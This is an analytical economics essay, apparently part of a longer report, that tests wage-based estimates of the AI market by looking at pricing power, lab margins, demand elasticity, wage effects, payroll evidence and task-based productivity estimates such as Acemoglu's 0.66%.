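The share of a saved wage that a seller can charge, p, is probably near the low end in customer support, because many vendors compete there and most queries don't need the best model available. The case for a higher p has to rest on work where buyers can't easily switch vendors.

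### What could keep prices up

Switching costs are one candidate. Once a company has connected an AI agent to its records and staff have learned how to check its output, changing supplier means repeating much of that work. 张 reports that Anthropic has won stickier contracts in finance and law, and that Microsoft and Google sell AI models bundled with their cloud services, which makes leaving expensive. In *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, the economist Brad DeLong agrees that this kind of value lasts, but he places it in trusted data, workflow and reliability, and therefore mostly with whoever controls those, which may be the customer. Sellers also have to compete to win the contract, and may give away much of the later profit in discounts.

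Having few suppliers doesn't necessarily keep the price up. In the insurance example, two were enough to drive it down to cost, because either could have served every customer. If neither has the computing power to do that, the cheaper one fills up and the other can keep its higher price. This is roughly the situation now. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply.

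But scarcity raises the seller's costs along with its prices. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. About $5 billion of that was for short-term capacity, according to the research firm Sacra, and Nolan reports that such capacity costs significantly more than capacity under multiyear contracts. Much of the extra money customers pay because chips are scarce therefore goes to the owners of chips and data centers, such as SpaceX, which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. When enough new data centers open, scarcity will no longer support prices.

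DeLong expects the AI business to end up like the airlines, which are very useful to passengers but have rarely made much profit. Rivals can train a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one, leads disappear within months, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are spending heavily to stop anyone else from building a new platform. DeLong admits that he is assuming AI models will become a commodity, and that similar reasoning made him badly wrong about Google and Facebook. The comparison is a useful warning, but those two companies earn their money from advertisers who want to reach a vast audience, while AI labs mostly sell computing by the token. Most of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from token use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A token costs the same whether it replaces a lawyer's time or a clerk's.

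Subscription prices follow wages even less closely. 张 notes that ChatGPT's main paid plan has cost $20 a month since February 2023. If the plan saves 5% of the time of a worker paid $100,000 a year, the employer gets $5,000 of labor for $240, so p is about 0.05.

### Whether the best model earns a premium

Defenders of high market estimates reply that buyers want the best model rather than the cheapest adequate one, because the fee is small compared with the cost of a mistake. This is a good argument, and we can work out its limits.

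Suppose a task takes $100 of a lawyer's time, the best model gets it right 95 times out of 100, and the next best 90 times. If a failure means paying the lawyer to do the task, the better model avoids five failures per 100 tasks, which saves $5 a task. Its seller can therefore charge up to $5 more than the rival. If the rival charges $2, the leader can charge at most $7, and p is 0.07. If a failure costs $1,000 because the client loses money, the leader can charge up to $52, and p is about 0.5. If the rival's model can't do the task at all, the leader could charge close to $100 until the rival catches up. So p might be high for difficult work with expensive mistakes, but a benchmark lead alone doesn't make it high.

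There is good evidence that buyers pay for quality. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lorica. That rise would be hard to explain if competition had passed every cost saving on to customers. Price cuts have also been small compared with the fall in costs. Nolan reports that price reductions and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, around 3.4% of what it would otherwise have earned. By Epoch's figures, the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by 47% in a typical quarter. Most customers must have been moving to better models rather than staying on old ones and keeping the savings.

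Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that open-weight models are less of a threat to the leading labs than they seem, because the labs' own models also get cheaper at every level of ability. That is a reason to expect the labs to keep their customers, but the estimate of the whole market shrinks when the labs cut their prices, just as it does when an open model undercuts them.

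The premium also seems to depend on the seller's models staying ahead of competitors'. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz connects this to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's in practical use. One quarter is weak evidence, since some observers attribute the slowdown to the season, and Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again.

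The labs' gross margins, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, provide another test. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, estimated Anthropic's at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) reported, from documents OpenAI gave its shareholders, that OpenAI's was 39% in the first quarter, up from 33% a year earlier. OpenAI's margin for all of 2025 was 42%, according to 张. A margin of 44% means charging $1 for something that costs 56 cents to deliver. That price is well above cost, so the price war in the insurance example is not over. But the margin is far below the 91% that sellers in the running example would make at p = 1, and below the 70% to 80% that business software companies commonly report.

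A margin alone can't determine p. An AI that costs 56 cents to run for every dollar of labor it replaces, and sells for the full dollar, also has a margin of 44%. Long tasks in which an agent uses many tokens could fit this case. But the customer would save almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly companies have been buying. For routine work such as customer support, the published prices rule out this possibility.

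Gross margin also leaves out the cost of training the next model. In DeLong's summary, the cognitive scientist and AI industry critic Gary Marcus argues that a top model loses its edge within months, so labs must keep paying to train new ones. DeLong replies that this is true only if models keep improving quickly, in which case the few leading labs can charge more for better work or sell their models for new uses.

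Anthropic's accounts partly support each of them. If PitchBook's estimate is right, Anthropic spent about 56 cents of each dollar of second-quarter revenue on serving customers and 36 cents on research, staff and everything else, leaving 8 cents of operating profit. In the third quarter it lost about 3 cents on each dollar. Excluding share-based pay and charitable gifts, its margin was still 15%, down from 19%.

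## Testing the wage bill: what happens to wages, jobs and demand

A forecaster who applies M = W × e × a × p to 2030 usually sets W to today's wage bill, perhaps with a few years of growth added. But if AI does enough work to justify a market in the trillions, the wage bill will change too. Customers will buy more of the work that becomes cheap, employers will hire fewer people for some jobs and more for others, and pay will change. Some of these effects make a wage-based estimate too high, and others make it too low.

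### Buying more of what gets cheap

Suppose AI makes a task ten times cheaper. Then p is 0.1, and the formula gives a market one-tenth the size of the old wages. This is right only if customers buy exactly as much of the work as before, and usually they buy more. Economists measure the response with the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, quantity changes as price to the power of minus the elasticity. Spending is price times quantity, so

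new spending = old spending × (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

The table applies this to a tenfold fall in price. The last column uses the running example, in which AI takes over US work that earned $3.2 trillion.

| Elasticity | Amount of work bought | Total spending | Sellers' revenue in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 0.1 times the old level | $320 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times | $1.0 trillion |
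| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged | $3.2 trillion |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | $10.1 trillion |

The top row shows the formula as written, which multiplies by p and leaves out any response of demand to price. At an elasticity of 1, sellers charge a tenth of the old wage but still collect the full $3.2 trillion, the same figure a forecaster would get by mistakenly setting p to 1.

Nobody knows which row fits most work. The number of insurance claims depends mainly on accidents and storms, so demand for claims work probably has an elasticity close to zero. Demand for software might be much more elastic, since most companies want many programs they can't afford. The bottom row is hard to believe for the economy as a whole, because $10.1 trillion is almost a third of US GDP and customers would have to buy 32 times as much of the work.

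Most tasks are also one step in a larger product, which limits how much demand for them grows when they get cheaper. Suppose drafting makes up 30% of the cost of a legal case, and AI cuts the cost of drafting by 90%. The whole case becomes 27% cheaper. If demand for cases has an elasticity of 1.5, clients bring about 60% more of them. But each case needs a fixed amount of drafting, so spending on drafting still falls to 16% of its old level. Lawyers still do the rest of the work on each case, and the extra cases raise the total amount of human work by 12%, even though AI now does the drafting. With an elasticity of 0.5, clients would bring only 17% more cases, and human work would fall by 18%.

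### Work that nobody paid for before

A wage bill can't include work that no employer has ever paid for. *AI Dark Output*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, treats such work as one kind of "dark output", meaning value that AI produces and economic statistics miss or distort. The other kind is work that people used to do and AI now does. The firm's example of new work is the literature review, which it says cost $2,000 before AI and $2 after. At $2, people run one before every project.

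That example supports high market estimates less than it seems to. A company that used to commission five reviews a year spent $10,000 on them. If it now runs 500, a hundred times as many, it spends $1,000. The seller gains most from companies that never commissioned a review, because their spending is new and isn't counted in any wage bill. SemiAnalysis expects new work to become much larger than replaced work in the long run, and reports anecdotal signs that new work already accounts for a large share of AI spending. That evidence is weak, and SemiAnalysis concedes that the split between new and replaced work is hard to observe from outside.

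SemiAnalysis also argues that GDP would fall by $9,990 if a company stopped buying a $10,000 human resources service and did the work itself with $10 of tokens. This is a mistake, because GDP leaves out purchases between companies to avoid double counting. The provider loses $10,000 of income, but the customer's profit rises by $9,990, so the money stays in the economy and moves from wages to profits. The argument works better for households. When a family drafts a will for 50 cents instead of paying a lawyer $150, the legal industry's recorded output falls by $150.

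### Bottlenecks

The legal example is a small case of Baumol's cost disease, which economists have studied since the 1960s. A barber takes as long over a haircut as in 1950, but barbers' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or barbers would leave for other jobs. So haircuts grow more expensive compared with televisions, which factories make with less and less labor. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of GDP while those with slow growth expand. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the idea to AI and suggested that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

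Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later worked out numbers for this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They describe production as a set of tasks that can't easily stand in for one another, and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Any value below 1 means that when one task gets cheaper, its share of total spending falls. For example, suppose half of all spending goes to tasks that AI then makes ten times cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.3, their share drops to about 17%, and the tasks that people still do make up the other 83%.

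Computers are the best evidence that this happens. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income that goes to computers, as a return on owning them, rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Over those decades computers spread into nearly every office and took over an enormous amount of clerical work. Prices fell faster than use grew. (The figures come from 2024 data, so they miss most of the current boom in AI data centers.)

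Farming is a more extreme case. Two centuries ago most workers were farmers, and sizing the market for farm machinery by their earnings would have given a figure of more than half of all the pay in the country. Machines later took over nearly all of that work. But Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* points out that because the relative price of food fell sharply, labor's share of GDP didn't collapse. Workers moved to other industries, and total pay kept growing along with the economy.

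In the lecture slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones calculates that because software is about 2% of GDP, an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer. This holds only if software keeps to the tasks it does now. An AI company that sizes its market by wages assumes that software will spread into tasks that people do. If it does, the relevant share of GDP is much bigger than 2%.

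Jones and Tonetti's model allows for such spreading. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines can do the last tasks holding it back. Both simulations depend on an estimate of how many tasks the economy has already automated, which Jones and Tonetti made by querying ChatGPT's research tool. They call the paper preliminary and this measurement "heroic".

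An economy can also change completely while the automated sector's share of GDP shrinks. Coey (2025) makes this point against people who use cost disease to play down AI, arguing that the share falls because the output has become so abundant that its price plummets. That is a good reason not to infer AI's importance from its sellers' revenue, or their revenue from its importance.

### Pay when machines can do the work

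In Baumol's account, people move to the tasks that machines can't do and the wage bill recovers. Whether this continues depends on how many such tasks are left. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens as they run out. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can perform every task a person can.

In one model, machines or people can do any task that takes less than a certain amount of computation, and only people can do the rest. That threshold rises every year. At first this raises wages, because cheap machine output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But workers also crowd into a shrinking set of tasks, and eventually there are more of them than those tasks need. The extra workers then compete directly with machines, and everyone's pay falls to what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

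Investment pushes wages up, because more machines produce more output from the automated tasks, which need more human work to go with them. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to the capital stock. In the model's starting position, machines can do 61% of tasks. If the capital stock stayed the same, the threshold for the collapse would be about 82%, and wages would fall to a little over a third of their starting level.

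Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines learn 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in five years | Machines can do everything after five years | Collapse after about three years |
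| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

In the two AGI scenarios, the wage bill W collapses just as exposure e approaches 1. A forecaster who multiplies the exposure of the 2040s by the wage bill of 2026 is therefore combining values that never occur together. The resulting estimate is not necessarily too high, because output in those scenarios eventually grows by 18% a year and machine income soon exceeds the entire old wage bill, though the sellers of AI might get only part of it. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first and later perhaps no more than other capital.

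In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, asks where wages settle in the long run. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live music is probably supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does all of the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, and some supplementary work remains entirely human.

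Pay then depends on the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. If a machine can do an hour of a translator's work with $20 of computing, no customer will pay the translator more than $20 an hour. A translator who accepts that wage still has a job, and the price ratio measured against the new wage is 1. But if translators used to earn $60 an hour, an estimate that uses the old wage bill with p = 1 is three times too high.

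Restrepo concludes that labor's share of income goes to zero, because computing keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. Yet total wages end up no lower than before AGI. To prove this, he imagines a group of workers who set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before. They would earn the old wage there. If the wage outside were lower, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which is impossible because the economy is already producing as much as it can.

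This result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models make different assumptions about capital. Restrepo's workers start with no computing power and need no other equipment, so they can recreate the old economy by themselves. In Korinek and Suh's model, the old wage depended on a large stock of capital that worked alongside people. Once that capital can do the work alone, workers who set up a separate economy can't take it with them, and their pay falls to what they could produce without capital. Real workers use offices, vehicles and land, so the second case looks more realistic, at least until investment catches up. Restrepo notes that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources.

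How fast wages change depends on what holds automation back. If computing is scarce, Restrepo finds that employers automate gradually and each group's wages move smoothly. If computing is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, a group's pay can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last of that group's tasks. Jones's slides illustrate the difference with radiologists and Uber drivers. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more of them today and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Driving is nearly all of an Uber driver's job, so Jones expects self-driving cars to lower drivers' pay.

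### What payroll records show so far

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by how much of their work AI could affect.

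They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, it still grew by about 4%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that AI destroyed 19% of the exposed jobs. The gap exists mainly because employers hire fewer young people, not because they dismiss more, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the work.

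Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused all of the gap. It shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT. The gap is also smaller in national surveys, a difference that their summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces mostly to education, health care and public administration. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

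SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs, in Britain as well as the United States. But those effects begin in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so AI may not have started the decline.

Layoffs attract more attention than slow hiring, but it would take a great many of them to change W much. Suppose companies blamed AI for 200,000 layoffs and each job had paid $100,000 a year. Those wages would total $20 billion, about an eighth of 1% of the US wage bill. Counting these layoffs could also overstate or understate AI's effect, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and a company that stops hiring graduates lays nobody off.

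This matters less for W than for the people concerned, because workers in their early twenties are few and earn relatively little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay has hardly responded so far. SemiAnalysis points out that average pay can mislead here. If a firm employs five juniors at $50,000 and five seniors at $150,000, and doesn't replace two juniors who leave, average pay rises from $100,000 to $112,500 even though nobody got a raise. The firm's wage bill falls by 10%.

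### Labor's shrinking share

US employers' spending on labor has grown more slowly than the economy, so it has fallen to about half of GDP. Each percentage point of GDP is about $325 billion a year, roughly the size of the AI market in the running example at p = 0.1. A forecaster who assumes W grows in line with GDP could therefore be wrong by as much as the size of that market, even before considering AI.

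The decline in labor's share does not prove that AI is already replacing labor. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, quotes analysts at the Bank of America Institute who saw recent productivity gains going to corporate profits while labor's share fell. But Morningstar notes that productivity growth picked up well before most companies used AI, and suggests that a shortage of workers pushed employers to invest in labor-saving equipment.

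The economic historian Robert Allen coined the term "Engels' pause" for the period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person rose but wages stagnated. He told the Financial Times that the United States and Britain have been in a similar pause since the early 1970s.

Wilkins reports in *Tech CEOs Say AI Is Ushering in an Age of Abundance* that labor compensation was 75% to 76% of consumer spending from 2013 until the pandemic and fell below 72% in late 2025, a gap of about $1 trillion a year. The economist Dean Baker thinks that rising share prices, driven by enthusiasm for AI, have let people spend more than their pay would support. If he is right, AI has lowered this ratio by raising spending, so the drop is weak evidence of how much work AI has taken over.

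Economists in a Wall Street Journal survey were split almost evenly on whether AI is already reducing employment, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. Jason Furman put the total effect at "small to zero", while David Autor expected the effect to arrive within five to ten years.

### The Citrini scenario

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published by Citrini Research in February 2026 and written with the investor Alap Shah, is a fictional memo from June 2028, when unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI, which improves and replaces more workers. Those workers then spend less, so companies that sell to them cut costs again, with "no natural brake". Citrini Research presented this as a scenario, not a prediction.

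In one of its examples, a company cuts its yearly spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. It spends $15 million more on AI and $30 million less on labor, so p is 0.5, about three times the price ratio in the support example. The scenario therefore assumes a favorable price for AI sellers as well as a large loss for workers.

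Of the $30 million that the staff no longer earn, half goes to the AI company and half becomes the employer's profit or lower prices for its customers. Frank Flight at Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, made this shift of income the core of his reply. As Lichtenberg summarizes it, the scenario works only if labor income collapses and the owners of capital never spend what they gain.

Flight's point is correct as accounting, but demand could still fall. Suppose the workers would have spent 90 cents of each dollar and the people who now receive the money spend 50 cents. Consumer spending falls by $12 million, rather than the full $30 million. If companies borrow the extra savings to build data centers, total demand does not fall. If nobody wants to borrow, demand drops until lower interest rates, lower prices or government spending make up the difference. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom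 scenario captivating Wall Street* lists the speed of the job cuts and the lack of any strong response from Washington among the scenario's questionable assumptions.

Flight also argued that the price of computing would act as a brake. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing than companies use now, which would raise its price, and employers keep a person when computing costs more. This is Restrepo's gradual transition, in which scarce computing sets the pace. The brake would weaken as new data centers opened and models became more efficient. Flight also cited an 11% rise over the year in postings for software engineers, which was good evidence against a collapse in early 2026 but weak evidence about 2028.

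*A New Kind of AI Worry*, from the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center, calls the essay one catalyst for a sell-off in which IBM's shares fell 13% in a day and software stocks traded a third below their peak. The center then asked its panel of finance experts whether an AI productivity boom in services would substantially lower the value of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. One panelist, Anil Kashyap, objected that large organizations would have to respond "way, way more quickly than is plausible". The question was about share prices, so the answers don't rule out trouble for workers.

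The critics argue most convincingly against the scenario's speed and its endless spiral. Their case is weaker against a slower version that the investor Paul Kedrosky raised during the same debate, another Engels' pause, in which output and profits grow for decades while wages barely move. This would not require a crash, and employers and AI companies could prosper. But a market estimate that assumed wages would keep up with GDP would overshoot by more every year.

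## Building the estimate task by task

A wage-based estimate starts from a whole wage bill and works down. Economists who want to know how much AI will add to output usually add up cost savings over individual work tasks instead. This task-based estimate needs its own values for exposure and adoption, so it is a useful check on e and a.

To estimate the wages AI could replace at a small accounting firm, for example, an analyst lists the firm's tasks and the share of its pay that goes to each. The analyst marks the tasks AI could speed up, then drops any where the AI would cost more than the saved time is worth. Finally, the analyst multiplies the pay for each remaining task by the fraction of time saved and adds up the results.

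| Task | Share of pay | Could AI speed it up? | Would it pay? | Time saved | Saving as a share of all pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 20% | Yes | Yes | 50% | 10% |
| Reading handwritten receipts | 10% | Yes | No, there are too few | None | 0% |
| Advising clients | 70% | No | | None | 0% |

The firm saves 10% of its payroll. If payroll is 60% of its costs, total costs fall by 6%, so it can prepare the same accounts with 6% fewer resources. Repeating this calculation for every occupation in a country, weighted by total pay, gives an estimate of the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital.

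### Why the savings add up

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved the theorem that justifies the last step. In a competitive economy, a small improvement in one activity raises TFP by the size of the improvement times the activity's share of GDP. If a task accounts for 10% of GDP and its cost falls by 10%, TFP rises by about 1%.

When a task gets slightly cheaper, firms buy more of it, move workers to other tasks and adjust their prices. A forecaster can ignore these adjustments if firms were already spending each dollar where it was worth most, because moving a few dollars from one use to another then gains them almost nothing.

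It can't be ignored when the change is large. The table below shows the effect of making a task that accounts for 10% of all spending either 10% or 90% cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, the same quantity as in Jones and Tonetti's model, measures how readily firms switch toward a task when it gets cheaper.

| | Gain if the task gets 10% cheaper | Gain if it gets 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Share × saving | 1.0% | 9% |
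| Elasticity 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 1.0% | 15% |
| Elasticity 1 | 1.1% | 26% |
| Elasticity 1.5 | 1.1% | 48% |

With the small saving, the gain is nearly the same in every row. With the large one, the true gain could be anywhere from 10% to 48%, and multiplying the share by the saving underestimates it in every case. Some forecasters use the logarithm of the cost reduction instead of the percentage saved, which comes close to the row for an elasticity of 1. That is too high if tasks are hard to substitute for one another. The choice between the percentage and the logarithm explains a good part of the disagreement between published estimates.

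The theorem has other limits. A sum over today's tasks leaves out new products and new kinds of work. The theorem also relies on competitive markets, where prices are close to costs, because it uses each task's share of spending to measure how much the task matters.

### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known task-based estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, concluded that AI would raise American TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is the total for the decade. (The paper circulated in May 2024 and came out in a journal in 2025, so other authors cite it under either year.) The whole calculation fits on one line:

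20% exposed × 23% worth automating × 27% labor saving × 53.5% labor share = 0.66%

Multiplying the last two factors gives the 14.4% cost saving that summaries of the paper usually cite. Acemoglu warned that accurate values for these inputs don't exist yet and that readers should treat the numbers as suggestive.

**Exposure, 20%.** Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. Each rating is the share of the task AI could do, in steps of a quarter, including with software that developers might yet build on top of language models. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if its rating was above one half, then weighted occupations by their pay. With this cutoff, exposure would be zero if AI could do exactly half of every task, yet a task counts in full if AI can do three-quarters of it.

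**Worth automating, 23%.** The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. They asked when a vision system would cost less than paying workers to do the same visual tasks. In one example, five bakers earning $48,000 each spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a custom system costs.

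The weakest input is the 23%, which Acemoglu applied to every kind of AI because he had no other source. He admitted that this step was "not an innocuous" one. A company has to build or adapt a vision system for each purpose, but it can rent a general language model by the token and use it for thousands of different tasks. In customer support, where the AI fee is 10% to 20% of the labor cost, price alone would rule out few exposed tasks. Acemoglu did test a faster fall in costs, of 10% a year, which he considered quite aggressive. That raised the share to 30% and the total gain to about 0.9%. Zhu's price index for language models, the more cautious of the two discussed earlier, fell by about 40% a year. But Acemoglu meant the cost of a whole working system, including programmers and data, and those costs fall more slowly than the price of a token.

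The 27% labor saving is the average result of two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave office workers short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed customer service agents, who worked about 14% faster after getting an AI assistant. In a third experiment, programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster. Acemoglu left it out of his main estimate because it was too narrow. Including it raises the ten-year gain to 0.89%. All three experiments used AI tools older than GPT-4.

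The experiments measured labor savings, but firms also pay for buildings, machines and software. Acemoglu therefore multiplied the savings by **labor's share of costs**, which is 53.5% in the industries where exposed tasks are common. The figure comes from ordinary national accounts data, which nobody disputes much.

Acemoglu thought that 0.66% was probably too high. The experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn because they have a clear measure of success, such as whether a program runs. Diagnosing a persistent cough is harder for AI to learn because often nobody finds out for sure what caused it, and an AI trained on doctors' decisions would tend to do about as well as the average doctor. He classified about 27% of exposed work as hard to learn and assumed savings of 7% there, which lowered the total to 0.53%. The 7% is a guess, half of the customer service result.

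When productivity rises, firms also invest more, which adds to output. Including that investment turns Acemoglu's 0.66% into a GDP gain of about 1.16% over ten years, or 0.12 percentage points a year. This is the low end of the range of 0.12 to 3.5 points that other authors quote for published estimates.

In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a ten-year gain of roughly 0.55%, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

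### Rerunning the sum in 2026

Three of the four inputs now have better replacements, or at least more recent ones.

The first input is the labor saving. Anthropic lists time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14% from randomized trials, along with one trial in which AI slowed people down. Those trials mostly used older models. F-Prime reports that AI has handled about half of customer support chats and emails, which is about half of the staff time for answering them. Eloundou and colleagues' best-known exposure measure counts a task only if AI could at least halve the time it takes. A 50% saving is consistent with this definition, and 27% is not. But 50% is still a little optimistic, since only one of the listed trials reached it.

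Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used an average exposure of about 35% of work across sectors. Their figure is higher than Acemoglu's 20% mainly because they treat partly exposed tasks differently, so both values are defensible.

The share of exposed work for which firms will use AI within ten years is the hardest input to estimate. The 50% in the table below comes from the running example and is only an assumption. Acemoglu expected slow adoption partly because fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019. According to Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, the World Bank now puts the share of US firms that use some form of AI at 42.7%. Many of those firms use it only lightly, so the number can't be used directly in the formula, but it makes 23% of exposed work by the mid-2030s look low.

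| Inputs | Exposed | Used | Labor saved | TFP gain over ten years | Labor productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.12 |
| Newer saving | 20% | 23% | 50% | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| Wider use as well | 20% | 50% | 50% | 2.7% | 0.5 |
| Wider exposure as well | 35% | 50% | 50% | 4.7% | 0.8 |

All rows use a labor share of 53.5%, and the last column allows for extra investment as Acemoglu does. Changing three inputs by ordinary amounts raises the estimate sevenfold. None of the new values requires AI to improve, except perhaps the 50% saving in occupations where nobody has run a trial.

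Executives' estimates fall in the same range. In a National Bureau of Economic Research survey, which Orrell summarizes, they estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years and would add 0.6 a year over the next three. Executives can't observe this effect very precisely, and some have AI budgets to justify. But their estimate of 0.2 for the early years of adoption is higher than Acemoglu's average for the whole decade.

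### Where the rival estimates differ

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other values from the research literature into Acemoglu's formula and got between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year of extra TFP growth, with a median of 0.68. The median is about ten times Acemoglu's TFP result, a gap that requires higher values for at least two inputs. If AI were worth using for every exposed task, his total would rise only by a factor of 4.3, and if all work in the economy were exposed instead, it would rise fivefold.

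*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the OECD's estimate, by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief. In that summary, roughly 30% of tasks are exposed to AI, 20% of those are worth automating, and the cost saving is 30%, which adds 0.18 points a year to TFP growth. Acemoglu's figure is about 0.07, mostly because he multiplies the saving by labor's share of costs and the OECD calculation, at least in this rough form, does not. His share of exposed tasks worth automating is slightly higher than the OECD's, and his labor saving of 27% is nearly the same.

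The three economists' published range is higher, at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labor productivity, because they also consider faster adoption and count the benefits that pass from one industry to another. In a follow-up paper, they lowered their estimates to account for Baumol's cost disease, since industries will gain unequally from AI. himaginary (2025) explains in *奇跡か伝説か?* ("Miracle or myth?"), a Japanese economics blog, that the effect is largest when consumers won't switch between industries' products and workers can't easily move. Among the countries the paper compares, Japan loses the most from this effect.

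Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but widens the range of exposed occupations and assumes that adoption follows the path of the commercial web and cloud computing. It projects a gain of about 1.5% by 2035. Unlike most of these estimates, it has a realistic time path. The contribution to growth peaks in the early 2030s and then fades, because AI can't take over the same task twice. An annual rate calculated by dividing a ten-year gain by ten can therefore be mistaken for a permanent one.

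*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experimental study of consultants, data analysts and managers, found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time for a task by 8%. It projected this forward, multiplied 19.9% exposure by a 175.1% productivity effect and a 57% labor share, and estimated a gain of about 20% over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's.

Part of the reason is that the calculation drops the 23%. It also treats the 175.1% as a saving, but the saving on a task can't exceed 100% of its cost. If the figure means that workers produce 2.75 times as much per hour, each piece of work takes 36% of the old time, a saving of 64%. With 64% in place of 175.1%, the same inputs give a gain of about 7%, or about 1.7% with the 23% restored.

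In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that current AI models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth. It had Claude read 100,000 anonymized conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and would have taken without it. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by 80%. Anthropic then matched the conversations to O*NET tasks, counted zero gain for tasks that never appeared, weighted the gains by pay, and assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years.

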